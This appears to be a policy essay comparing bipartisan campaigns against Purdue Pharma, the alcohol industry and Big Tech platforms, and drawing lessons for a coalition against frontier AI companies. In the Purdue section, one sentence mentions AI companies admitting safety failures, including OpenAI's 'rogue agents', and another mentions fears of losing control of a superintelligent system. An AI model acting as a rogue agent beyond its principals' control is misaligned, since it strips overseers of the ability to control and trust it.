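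The bill had at least one prominent Republican supporter, Idaho attorney general Lawrence Wasden, who testified for it on June 8, 2021, at a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *The SACKLER Act and Other Policies to Promote Accountability* (2021). He objected that the Sacklers had kept his case away from an Idaho judge and jury. He also said that federal appeals courts disagreed about whether bankruptcy judges could grant such immunity, so the family's protection depended partly on where Purdue had filed. Conservatives could support this argument without opposing business in general.

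Republicans on the committee didn't take up the bill. Maloney twice asked Comer whether he would cosponsor it, and Comer replied that the courts were already holding the Sacklers accountable and that Democrats might do more harm than good by interfering. He had made much the same argument in December. The Hill's *Tlaib, Democrats slam GOP calls for border oversight to fight opioid crisis* reports that he called the hearing "just show" because the bill was before the Judiciary Committee instead.

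The SACKLER Act never became law. Republican reluctance is a good explanation for its slim chances in the Senate, where the parties had 50 seats each and most bills need 60 votes. It doesn't explain why the House never passed the bill, since Democrats controlled that chamber and could have passed it without Republican votes. Time was also short, because the bankruptcy court was due to consider the Sacklers' plan in August, about two months after the hearing.

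At the June hearing, Republicans also turned to a different enemy. Comer agreed that the Sacklers had played an enormous part in the epidemic, but he wanted the committee to investigate fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that smugglers were bringing across the Mexican border. He joked that Maloney had started a "committee book club" because one witness, Patrick Radden Keefe, had just published a book about the Sacklers, and he added that Keefe had donated only to Democrats and groups linked to them. In December Comer had treated the case against Purdue as common ground, but now he associated the best-known writer on it with the Democrats.

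The Republicans' two press releases show the change. The December headline said that the Sacklers and Purdue "Profited Off Human Misery". The June headline, on the House Oversight Committee's *Opioid Epidemic Hearing Wrap Up* (2021), was "Biden Must Secure the Border to Slow the Opioid Epidemic". In the June release, Republicans blamed Biden, Mexican cartels and China, but Comer still offered to work with any Democrat to hold the Sacklers accountable.

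Democrats responded as if he were changing the subject. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan said the drug dealers were families like the Sacklers, "not immigrants or China", according to The Hill. Alexis Pleus, who founded a campaign group after her son died of an overdose, called the Sacklers the greatest "family cartel" in American history. She and the Democrats still blamed the Sacklers, but now described them in the terms Republicans used for their new villain, the drug cartels.

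Republicans had good reasons to talk about fentanyl. Jim Carroll, Trump's former drug policy director, testified that fentanyl was by then causing most overdose deaths and that doctors had cut opioid prescriptions by about a third in four years. Changing the bankruptcy code also wouldn't have kept any fentanyl out of the country. But Tlaib's side had a point too, because Purdue could share the blame for the addiction of people who later died from fentanyl. Miller, the West Virginia Republican, had said in December that 75% of people who began using opioids in the 2000s started with prescription drugs.

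However, politics must have affected the timing. Smugglers had been bringing in fentanyl for years, and Miller had mentioned it in December, when Trump was still president. By June, Biden was in office and Republicans could blame him for the border. They were still arguing over it after they won the House. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer* (2023) quotes Comer, by then the committee's chairman, linking the cartels' activity to Biden's "border crisis". News From The States' *U.S. House Judiciary's debut hearing on the border centers on blame* describes the Judiciary Committee arguing over fentanyl while some Republicans sought to impeach Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary.

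The issue became more partisan as attention moved from Purdue to the border, but that shift can't be the only cause, because attorneys general had already divided by party in 2019, when the Sacklers were still the main target. Later, the two sides also disagreed about which villain deserved attention.

It also shows that a villain can have no defenders and still fail to unite people. No member of Congress defends drug cartels, which are even less popular than Purdue. The parties still fought over them, because blaming cartels led directly to blaming a president for letting them operate, whereas Purdue had committed its crimes under presidents of both parties.

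This evidence is about politicians, whose reasons for changing the subject may matter little to voters. A Republican in West Virginia whose brother became addicted to OxyContin may blame the Sacklers as much as ever and also want a stronger border. To find out whether voters followed their leaders, pollsters would need to have asked the same people, before and after 2021, how much they blamed drug companies, doctors, smugglers and the government.

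### What made Purdue an easy villain

Critics of Purdue could name the people in charge. The Sacklers owned the whole company and held most seats on its board until 2018. Investigators had emails in which Richard Sackler called people who abused the drug "reckless criminals" and pressed managers for higher sales. Frontier AI companies have equally famous leaders, but the companies compete with one another, and some have millions of shareholders. Their leaders also disagree in public about regulation, which makes it harder to blame them all for the same decision.

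The guilty pleas were probably even more important. Comer didn't have to trust Democrats, journalists or the plaintiffs' lawyers, because Purdue had admitted to crimes. A guilty plea may work like the warning from nonpartisan experts in Myrick's China experiment, which divided the parties less than a warning from the Trump administration did. AI companies have admitted to safety failures, including OpenAI's rogue agents, but they have not similarly confessed to deceiving regulators for profit, so partisans can still reject accusations against the companies as exaggerated or politically motivated.

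Purdue's critics could also cite a death toll. Maloney said in 2021 that the Sacklers had "killed almost half a million people", but that is roughly the number of Americans who had died from all opioids over two decades, including heroin and illegal fentanyl. Healey had stronger evidence, because her investigators had linked death certificates in Massachusetts to hundreds of Purdue's patients. Critics have publicly blamed AI companies for some individual deaths, such as the suicides of children who had talked to chatbots, but for nothing on this scale. The worst harms that AI companies' critics fear, such as losing control of a superintelligent system, haven't happened. Republicans and Democrats can look at the same overdose figures, but to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe they have to decide whose forecasts to believe.

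Purdue had few open defenders by 2020. Some patients still needed its painkillers, but another company could make them, and neither party's economic plans depended on the Sacklers. AI companies are in a much stronger position. Trump promotes them as part of the race with China, investors have put vast sums into them, and many voters use their products. Like Purdue, they have famous bosses and have been involved in some deaths that parents can describe to Congress, but they lack most of the weaknesses that made Purdue safe for Republicans to condemn.

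Purdue's opponents also had an easier bargain to make than a coalition against AI companies would. They were mostly arguing about how much money was owed for past harm, and people who want $3 billion and people who want $10 billion can agree on a figure in between. AI rules would affect what companies may build in the future, and people who want to ban superintelligence can't compromise so easily with people who only want better testing.

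The attorneys general eventually agreed without help from Congress. Each had a claim worth money, and the courts ruled that the Sacklers couldn't cancel it without the state's consent. State officials could gain similar leverage over AI companies by suing them for harm to consumers or children, and some Republicans might find a lawsuit about a particular injury more acceptable than a new federal regulator. But those suits would rest largely on state law, so a broad federal preemption law could weaken them.

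## The alcohol industry: can allies with different reasons share an enemy for long?

Most of Purdue's critics condemned it for profiting from addiction. Opponents of the alcohol industry have had much less in common. Some believed that drinking was a sin, while others did not object to drinking but distrusted the companies that sold alcohol. American campaigners have twice built large alliances of such people, one that changed the Constitution and a later one that got a small warning label onto beer cans.

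### The saloon as the enemy

Protestant reformers founded the Anti-Saloon League in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, and it soon became the country's most powerful lobby for prohibition. The League attacked saloons and the businesses behind them. Brewers owned or financed many saloons, so the League could connect the corner bar, where men spent their wages and party bosses bought votes, to a rich national industry.

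This made the drinker a victim. Judith Ellen Foster, an Iowa lawyer and suffragist, had already argued in an 1888 campaign manual that a ban's main purpose for individuals was to "protect the young men from the allurements of the saloon" (quoted in Mirza and Pallotta, *Prohibition Amendments*). A mother could support that without condemning her son. The Eighteenth Amendment later took the same approach. It banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks but not consuming them, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center points out.

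The League also avoided a quarrel over party politics that had split earlier campaigners. The Prohibition Party asked voters to leave their own parties, which few were willing to do. Members of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union argued so bitterly over their leaders' involvement in party politics that some left and founded a non-partisan union in 1890. The League backed candidates of either party. According to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2025), its leader Wayne Wheeler didn't care about a politician's party as long as the politician supported Prohibition.

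Suppose 10,000 people vote in a district, split evenly between the Democrat and the Republican, and 500 of them care more about closing saloons than about anything else. If these 500 usually split evenly too, but the League persuades them all to back the Republican, he wins by 5,250 votes to 4,750. The Democrat can prevent this only by also promising to vote against the saloons, and then the League gets what it wants whoever wins. Wheeler's method resembled the advice in *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* to cultivate champions in both parties.

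### Why different groups joined

Evangelical Protestants, especially Methodists and Baptists, were the core of the movement. They thought alcohol ruined souls as well as families. Populists, who came out of the farmers' revolt of the 1890s against banks and railroads, could see the liquor trade as another rich interest that corrupted politics. Progressives, reformers in both parties who expected government to cure social problems, blamed alcohol for poverty and the power of city political machines.

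Suffragists had two reasons to support Prohibition. A woman whose husband drank away his pay had little legal protection, and in most states she couldn't vote to change that. The liquor trade's lobby groups also campaigned against women's suffrage. But many of the suffragists' Southern Democratic allies on Prohibition opposed a national amendment giving women the vote.

William Jennings Bryan belonged to nearly all of these camps. He was an evangelical who supported women's suffrage, and both the Democrats and the Populists nominated him for president in 1896. On December 17, 1917, he spent most of the day watching the House of Representatives debate the Eighteenth Amendment and sending for absent supporters. His newspaper, The Commoner, described the scene in *Prohibition Amendment Submitted to States*. When the amendment passed, eight votes above the two-thirds majority it needed, the congressman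 who had led the fight gave Bryan his seat.

### The votes of 1917

The Commoner also printed the House roll call by party. Fascinating Politics gives the party split for the August 1 Senate vote.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 36–12 (75% in favor) | 29–8 (78% in favor) | None | 65–20 |
| House | 141–64 (69% in favor) | 137–62 (69% in favor) | 4–2 | 282–128 |

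Fascinating Politics counts one of the House supporters as a Republican rather than a Democrat, but the party gap was close to zero either way. Sam Rayburn and John Nance Garner, Texas Democrats and both later Speakers of the House, voted on opposite sides. A congressman's district predicted his vote better than his party did. Democrats from New York City and Chicago mostly voted no, while Mississippi's legislators ratified the amendment about 15 minutes after taking it up.

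The votes somewhat overstate how many politicians wanted Prohibition. American Heritage's *1917 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1992) describes the shock of members who opposed Prohibition but had voted for the amendment, certain it would never become law. Three quarters of the states had to ratify it, so a nervous congressman could vote for it to please the League and leave the states to stop it.

The even split also doesn't show that left and right had united in the modern sense, because in 1917 each party had both reformers and conservatives. Prohibition deeply divided the country without dividing Democrats from Republicans. It divided Protestant small towns, roughly, from the big cities where many Catholic and Jewish immigrants lived. The campaign had changed what divided people, as McCoy and Somer's followers hope an anti-corporate campaign would, but the new division was by religion and ancestry.

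### The brewers' defense

The liquor trade's main answer was to defend people's right to drink. Businessmen and other opponents of Prohibition had organized "Personal Liberty Leagues" since 1867, arguing that the state had no business deciding what people drank. The leagues also tried to make saloons less offensive, for instance by asking them to close during church hours. Brewers presented beer as a mild, wholesome drink, unlike whiskey, and helped fund German-American groups that opposed Prohibition.

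That last alliance became a liability when the United States went to war with Germany in April 1917. American Heritage lists wartime restrictions and prejudice against brewers with German names among the reasons the amendment succeeded. Fascinating Politics notes that Americans renamed sauerkraut "liberty cabbage". In December the House voted 232 to 107 against an exemption for beer and light wine, so brewers had failed to separate themselves from distillers. The war also helped turn a campaign against a trade into one that exploited hostility toward German Americans, who couldn't escape it by leaving the brewing business.

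### After the saloons closed

Prohibition took effect in January 1920. The amendment prohibited "intoxicating" drinks without defining them, and Congress set the limit at half a percent alcohol, which banned ordinary beer. People who had joined the campaign mainly to get rid of saloons now had to defend a ban on beer with dinner.

The coalition had also lost its enemy. Legal brewers and distillers had closed, switched to other products or found an exempt use for alcohol, so voters who were unhappy about crime or bad whiskey blamed bootleggers and the government. Among the League's leaders, Wheeler favored strict enforcement, while Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publishing house, thought education would do more good. Women were also divided, and the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform campaigned for repeal, arguing that Prohibition violated citizens' rights and didn't work.

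In the presidential election of 1928, Southern Democrats who favored Prohibition had to choose between their party and their cause, a choice Wheeler's method was meant to avoid. The Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic New Yorker who opposed Prohibition, and the Republicans nominated Herbert Hoover, who supported it. Hoover won several Southern states, although hostility to Catholics also helped him.

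Repeal also had supporters in both parties. In 1932 James Beck, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Charles Linthicum, a Maryland Democrat who had voted against the amendment in 1917, proposed returning control of liquor to the states. Time's *National Affairs* reports that 145 opponents of Prohibition forced a vote on the proposal, the House's first clear test of the amendment since 1917. They lost, as they had expected. But the Depression had made legal brewing look like a source of jobs and tax revenue, and the Democrats won the 1932 elections on a platform that promised repeal. In February 1933 both chambers of Congress approved repeal by more than two to one, and the states completed ratification that December.

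Allies with different reasons therefore stayed together for about a quarter of a century while they sought the same law. They were much worse at staying together once they had it, because each group could compare the results with what it had hoped for. People who want an AI "pause" for different reasons could face the same problem if they got one.

### Schrad's account and its critics

Mark Lawrence Schrad's 2021 book *Smashing the Liquor Machine* presents temperance as communities protecting themselves against a "predatory" trade that had grown rich on the addictions of the poor, according to the book's description, reprinted by the UCLA International Institute. Schrad, a political scientist at Villanova University, rejects the usual picture of Prohibition as puritans interfering with other people's pleasures. According to Publishers Weekly, he finds leaders as different as Gandhi and Lenin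 in the movement and traces its links to abolition, labor rights and women's suffrage. If he is right, Prohibition was largely a revolt against an industry, which makes it an unusually close precedent for a campaign against AI companies.

Reviewers accept much of Schrad's argument but disagree with his conclusions. In Christianity Today, Heath Carter called the book a persuasive challenge to conventional wisdom but thought it merely turned the story's villains into heroes. The Critic's *Smashed stereotypes or revisionist reveries* objects that historians have long credited progressives with Prohibition, and that Schrad goes further by defending the policy itself as a righteous cause.

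In The Denver Gazette, a libertarian bartender and cocktail writer recommended Schrad's book but pointed to a tension between wanting to improve society and the coercion needed to do it. Schrad says prohibitionists cared more about restraining the liquor trade than about restricting individuals. That may well have been their intent, but a ban on selling something also restricts the people who want to buy it. Casting the industry as the villain made that easy to overlook until the law took effect.

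### Churches, parents and consumer advocates

Half a century after Prohibition was repealed, another alliance asked for much less than a ban on alcohol. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer health group in Washington, blamed brewers and winemakers for commercials that made drinking look glamorous to young people. In November 1983, it petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, to ban or limit alcohol advertising. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Refuses to Restrict Alcoholic Beverage Ads* (1985), 28 other groups backed the petition.

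The following year CSPI began collecting signatures for Project SMART ("Stop Marketing Alcohol on Radio and Television"). The National Parent-Teacher Association, the National Council on Alcoholism, and the United Methodist, Mormon and Southern Baptist churches supported the drive, which had more than 650,000 signatures by February 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Commercials for Beer, Wine Under Attack* (1985). The Mormon leadership also sent the Senate a statement supporting a ban or severe limits on the ads, which the church's magazine, Ensign, printed in *First Presidency Supports Ban on U.S. Alcohol Advertising* (1985).

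Some of the churches still disapproved of drinking altogether, while the parents' groups worried about children and CSPI about public health. The petition asked Congress either to end the commercials or to require equal time for health messages, so people could sign it whether they wanted the ads gone or only wanted viewers to hear both sides.

Mulock (1985), in *Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages*, a briefing for Congress, thought brewers might have more to fear from equal time than from a ban on commercials. From 1968 to 1971, broadcasters had to air one antismoking message for every four cigarette commercials. At the time of the briefing, there was fairly conclusive evidence that these messages had reduced demand for cigarettes, but experts still disagreed about whether the later ban on cigarette commercials had done so.

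Broadcasters, who earned about $750 million a year from beer and wine commercials, joined the brewers, winemakers and advertising agencies in opposing both. Stephen Lambright, a vice president of the brewer Anheuser-Busch, told the Senate that a ban would amount to telling 100 million consumers they were "doing something wrong merely by drinking a beer". He was repeating the old Personal Liberty argument, which treated an accusation against a company as an insult to its customers.

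Broadcasters also offered an alternative villain, the drunk driver. They planned a large campaign of public service announcements, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving cooperated even though the broadcasters and alcohol companies were allied against the ban. A New York Times clipping in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *American Association of Advertising Agencies* (1984) file describes this arrangement. In a letter in the same file, Carlton Turner, President Reagan's drug policy adviser, told an advertising executive that they both wanted to protect "corporate rights to advertise". Turner added that Congress might have to step in if companies didn't act responsibly.

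In April 1985 the FTC rejected the petition by four votes to one, saying it had no reliable basis for concluding that advertising significantly affected alcohol abuse. Mulock reports that no member of Congress had sponsored an outright ban on broadcast ads.

### A warning label with something for the industry

CSPI and its allies did better with warning labels, partly because Senator Strom Thurmond had wanted them since 1967. Thurmond was a South Carolina Republican and Southern Baptist who had run for president in 1948 as a segregationist. Orrin Hatch, a Mormon Republican from Utah, and Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat from Massachusetts, also supported an early version of the proposal, which is described in the Los Angeles Times' *Liquor Industry Gears Up to Fight Warning Labels on Alcoholic Beverages*.

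By 1988 Thurmond's partner in the House was John Conyers, a Black Democrat from Detroit and a veteran of the civil rights movement. Their partnership is a strong example of left and right agreeing on an issue. Their bill required five rotating warnings about driving, pregnancy, addiction, mixing alcohol with drugs, and the risks of hypertension, liver disease and cancer. The Reagan administration opposed labels, and the industry refused to attend the Senate hearing. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Urged to Adopt Alcohol Warnings* quotes Al Gore, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, inviting companies to come forward if they wanted a compromise.

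Thurmond privately reached a compromise with Wendell Ford, a Democrat from the whiskey-producing state of Kentucky, and the Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). One fixed label replaced the five rotating warnings. It warned about birth defects and impaired driving, and otherwise said only that alcohol "may cause health problems". Keller and Heckman's *40 Year Hangover* says that dropping the rotating warnings, including the one about cancer, helped the bill pass.

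*Alcohol Labeling* (Bray, 1989) attributes the industry's change of position to lawsuits. Families of children with fetal alcohol syndrome had begun to sue alcohol companies for failing to warn pregnant women, and a label could protect the companies in court. This explanation comes from a supporter of labels, and the trade groups declined to comment, but it fits the companies' behavior. In one case, lawyers for the maker of Jim Beam bourbon attacked the character of the mother, an alcoholic, and won. The conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer had sided with the company, complaining that lawsuits treated every "idiot and his self-inflicted wound" as a manufacturer's responsibility.

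Conyers turned against the final bill because it gave companies immunity from lawsuits without requiring them to name all the risks of drinking. Thurmond's stated aim was to educate consumers, which even a weak label would do better than none. Both men had blamed the industry and supported the original remedy, but the industry's counteroffer suited Thurmond's reasons for acting much better than Conyers's.

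Thurmond was also disappointed, complaining that the government's proposed letters, just two millimeters high, would defeat the purpose of the law. When the label appeared in November 1989, Gore called it "almost impossible to read", according to All About Beer's *Cancer Warning on Beer Packaging*. The act also stops states from requiring different warnings on containers. AI companies that want federal preemption could seek a similar bargain.

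### Advertising bills that failed

The campaigners again targeted alcohol advertising, with a new champion in Joseph Kennedy II, a Massachusetts Democrat and the son of Robert Kennedy. None of these bills became law.

| Year | Main sponsors | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | John Seiberling (Democrat) | Require equal broadcast time for messages about the harms of alcohol |
| 1990 | Joseph Kennedy II and Al Gore (Democrats) | Put five rotating health warnings in alcohol ads |
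| 1993 | Strom Thurmond (Republican) and Paul Simon (Democrat) | Put seven rotating health warnings in alcohol ads |
| 1996 | Joseph Kennedy II | Limit daytime and evening television ads for alcohol to pictures of the product with a voice-over |
| 1996 and 1997 | Joseph Kennedy II | Ban ads for liquor, but not beer or wine, on radio and television |

Warnings in alcohol ads had broad support. Their backers included the American Medical Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and a Southern Baptist commission (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Thurmond and Simon's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Sensible Advertising and Family Education Act* (1993), cited a 1990 Gallup poll in which nearly three quarters of people favored such warnings. Yet Rose, in *If It Feels Good, It Must Be Bad*, reports that Washington insiders gave Kennedy's version little chance even with Thurmond as a sponsor. The head of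 the FTC told Congress that the warnings could help but did not endorse the bill requiring them (Roanoke Times, *FTC Not Backing Warning Labels on Alcohol Ads*, 1990).

Most voters who approved of a warning probably didn't care enough to change their vote over it, and the League had drawn its power from people who did. The industry also had friends in both parties. Bray names Ford and two Republicans, Pete Wilson of California and Robert Kasten of Wisconsin, as senators from alcohol-producing states who sat on the Commerce Committee in 1988. When the West Virginia Democrat Robert Byrd later proposed changing the tax deduction for alcohol advertising, the Senate rejected the change 86 to 12, so most senators in each party must have opposed it. A lobbyist boasted in Adweek's *U.S. Senate Rejects Alcohol Advertising Tax Bill*, "We got to every senator that day."

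Leaders of both parties did find that they could safely attack one part of the industry, the distillers. Distillers had voluntarily kept their ads off radio since 1936 and off television since 1948. In June 1996 Seagram broke this practice by advertising whiskey on a Texas television station, and that November the distillers' trade association dropped the ban. *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998), an article in the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, reports that President Clinton and Trent Lott, the Republican leader of the Senate, both condemned the decision. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which had cooperated with broadcasters in 1985, planned to complain to regulators. Three of the four big networks refused liquor commercials.

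But Clinton didn't ask regulators to investigate beer and wine ads, which were far more common. Beer companies had spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. Support for Kennedy's bills suggests the same preference for the smaller target. His bill on all alcohol advertising, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Children's Protection from Alcohol Advertising Act of 1996* (1996), had three cosponsors when he introduced it, all Democrats. His bill on liquor alone attracted twelve, including four Republicans, according to ProPublica's *Just Say No Act* (1996). The comparison is rough because the twelve may include members who signed on later. Even the liquor bill died in subcommittee, as did the next year's version, according to ProPublica's *Just Say No Act* (1997). The Federal Communications Commission split two to two over whether to investigate liquor commercials.

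### Left, right and alcohol since then

Thurmond's work with Conyers and Simon is good evidence that politicians of the left and right can oppose the same industry, but much weaker evidence that opposing alcohol companies united the two sides. Religious conservatives supported the campaign, while Krauthammer and the Reagan administration preferred to leave drinkers and advertisers alone. Democrats led most of the advertising bills, but Ford, also a Democrat, protected Kentucky's distillers. The industry did not align itself with either party, and it still donates to both. None of this shows whether Baptists who signed CSPI's petition came to think better of liberals.

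Some cooperation continued after the bills failed. In 2003 CSPI started a campaign against alcohol ads in college sports with Tom Osborne, a Republican congressman and former football coach from Nebraska (CSPI, *Coaching legends help launch "alcohol-free sports TV" effort*). But CSPI later ran short of money and laid off all its alcohol policy staff except the director. The alliance had relied heavily on that one small office to keep churches, doctors and parents working together.

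No comparable national campaign appears to have formed in 2025 and 2026, though people of both parties may be cooperating less visibly. The main dispute is over cancer. In January 2025 Vivek Murthy, the outgoing surgeon general, publicized the link between alcohol and cancer and called for a new warning label. Food Safety Magazine expected delays because changing the label requires an act of Congress. The old label was still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Alcoholic Beverage Labeling* (2026).

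Supporters of a cancer warning are therefore trying to restore part of what Thurmond gave up in 1988, and the law he settled for makes it harder for them to begin by winning a warning in a sympathetic state. Courts have so far been reluctant to let alcohol companies use that law to block lawsuits too. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the few courts to consider the question have allowed certain state-law claims to proceed, but it sees an opportunity for the industry to try again.

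## Big Tech platforms: one enemy, two accusations

Critics of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) have often wanted opposite things from the companies, whereas the churches, parents and consumer advocates who disliked beer commercials all wanted fewer of them, though for different reasons. Many Republicans say the platforms take down too many posts, especially conservative ones, while many Democrats say they leave up too many, such as false claims about vaccines. Many Democrats also say the companies are monopolies that exploit users' personal data. Politicians of both parties accuse the companies of harming children.

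### What each side holds against the platforms

Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Republicans had complained about censorship for years, and many of them took the suspensions as proof that a few executives in California could silence a president. Many Democrats thought the platforms had acted too late, after letting lies about the election spread for months.

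In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the party gap depends heavily on the question.

| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media companies have too much power and influence in politics (2024) | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Social media sites probably censor political views on purpose (2024) | 93% | 74% | 19 points |
| The government should restrict false information online, even if that limits freedom of information (2023) | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
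| Tech companies should do so (2023) | 48% | 81% | 33 points |

The parties nearly agree in the first row, and someone building a coalition against Big Tech could cite that result, but the question doesn't cover what the companies should do differently. When Pew asked about false information, the gap was three times as large. The censorship question also leaves some disagreement unmeasured, because a Democrat who answered yes may have been thinking of X under Elon Musk, or may approve of removing some views.

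Harm to children divides people less. In another Pew survey from 2023, 81% of adults wanted platforms to get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. Since the parties are about the same size, most supporters of each must have agreed.

In the 2026 Senate race in Texas, the Democrat James Talarico denounced "predatory algorithms" and endorsed a social media ban for children under 16. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, had sued technology companies as the state's attorney general. CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* counts at least 35 Senate nominees that year who had sponsored bills to curb social media, started investigations or publicly attacked the companies over children.

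Republicans can sound much like Democrats on this subject. Marsha Blackburn (2026), a Republican senator from Tennessee, writes in *After Meta's Historic Settlement, Congress Must Protect Children Online* that Big Tech treated children as "nothing more than a profit source". She says internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, showed that 100,000 children on the two platforms received sexually explicit messages from adults each day and that executives refused to change the algorithms to stop it. This complete villain frame doesn't mention censorship or monopoly, so a Democrat could have signed it.

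### Section 230

The two accusations conflict over Section 230, part of a 1996 law. Under it, a website isn't legally the publisher of what its users write, so someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but generally not Facebook. Section 230 also protects websites that remove material in good faith, which makes it hard for the author of a deleted post to sue.

Democrats mostly want to weaken platforms' legal protection for posts they leave up, while Republicans mostly want to weaken it for posts they take down. Suppose a user falsely claims that a vaccine causes infertility. Both changes would punish the company, but liability for spreading the claim would give it a reason to delete the post, while liability for deleting lawful opinions would give it a reason to leave the post up.

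In January 2020 Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, called for Congress to revoke Section 230 because platforms were spreading falsehoods. Trump demanded its repeal later that year because he thought they were censoring conservatives. He vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it left Section 230 in place. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, so most legislators in his own party weren't willing to hold up military funding over the issue.

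Bills based on only one side's accusation did no better. In 2021 Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed making platforms liable for health misinformation that their algorithms promoted during a public health emergency. The Senate never voted on her bill. In 2023 House Republicans passed a bill, 219 to 206, to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful speech. The Democratic-controlled Senate didn't take it up.

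Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 only once, in 2018, when it removed immunity in some cases where websites promoted prostitution or helped sex traffickers. The law, known as FOSTA, passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2. Legislators could vote for it without deciding whether Facebook was biased against conservatives.

### An antitrust bill with two sets of supporters

In October 2020, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee published the results of a long investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. They accused all four of abusing monopoly power and recommended breaking up parts of their businesses. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, agreed with much of their analysis but rejected some of the strongest remedies. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, complained that the Democrats had ignored the real problem, that Big Tech was "out to get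 conservatives".

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act was the most promising bill of this period. Its Senate sponsors were Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on those platforms. Amazon, for example, couldn't have listed its own batteries above a rival's simply because it made them. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16 to 6, with five Republicans in favor.

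Some of those Republicans hoped the bill would also help conservatives whom platforms had treated unfairly. In June 2022 four Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Klobuchar to change the text so that nobody could use it to stop platforms from removing hate speech or misinformation. A clear exemption for content moderation would have reassured Schatz but given conservatives less reason to support the bill.

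Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, never scheduled a vote on the bill, although Klobuchar said she had enough support. Technology companies and their trade groups spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against it. Without a vote, nobody could tell how many senators would have supported the bill under pressure from their party leaders and the companies.

Two smaller antitrust measures did become law that December as part of a large spending bill. One raised filing fees for very large mergers, and the other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they chose. The House had approved the measures in September by 242 to 184, with 39 Republicans in favor. Congress could pass laws aimed at corporate power in general, but these laws changed how governments fund and pursue antitrust cases without restricting how Amazon or Google runs its business.

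### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it without objection and the House by 409 to 2.

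The law is good evidence that left and right can agree on a specific harm, but weaker evidence that a shared corporate villain helps unite them. The person who publishes the image commits the crime, while the platform has to remove it. Meta and Google supported the bill, which would have been less likely if its sponsors had wanted to punish them.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, goes much further into how platforms work. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the Senate version. Its central requirement, a "duty of care," would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors when designing features. If autoplay led teenagers to use an app compulsively, the company might have to redesign autoplay or be held responsible for the harm.

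The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in July 2024. Musk endorsed it that December, and Donald Trump Jr. wanted Congress to pass it immediately. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he supported its aim and objected to the details, which he feared could restrict speech. The House never voted on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

In 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, combined parts of 14 bills into a House version, the KIDS Act. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes how they changed it after criticism from safety advocates and state officials. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the new one left more protective state laws in place. It also held platforms responsible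 when they should have known that a user was a minor. It still had no duty of care, and platforms would only need reasonable policies for handling a shorter list of harms, which omitted several related to mental health.

The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29, 2026, by 267 to 117. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that required two thirds of the votes, or 256, so they needed Democrats. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that 162 Republicans and 104 Democrats voted in favor, and 32 Republicans and 85 Democrats against, though this breakdown is one vote short of the total. By these figures, 84% of the Republicans who voted and 55% of the Democrats supported the bill. KOSA, at least in this weaker form, no longer had the support of almost everyone in both parties.

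SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* reports that Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate". He and Blackburn refused to support any bill without a duty of care. On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended version of their own bill, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). On September 30, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request, as any single senator can.

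Paul argued that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid being sued. Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat, had voted for the bill in committee but worried that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed both versions on free speech grounds. Someone has to decide whether a platform took reasonable care to prevent a teenager's anxiety or eating disorder. A conservative might fear that a Democratic official would blame posts that oppose abortion, and a progressive that a Republican would blame posts about being gay. These fears may be exaggerated, since the duty of care applies to design, but they revive the dispute over removing posts in a bill about children.

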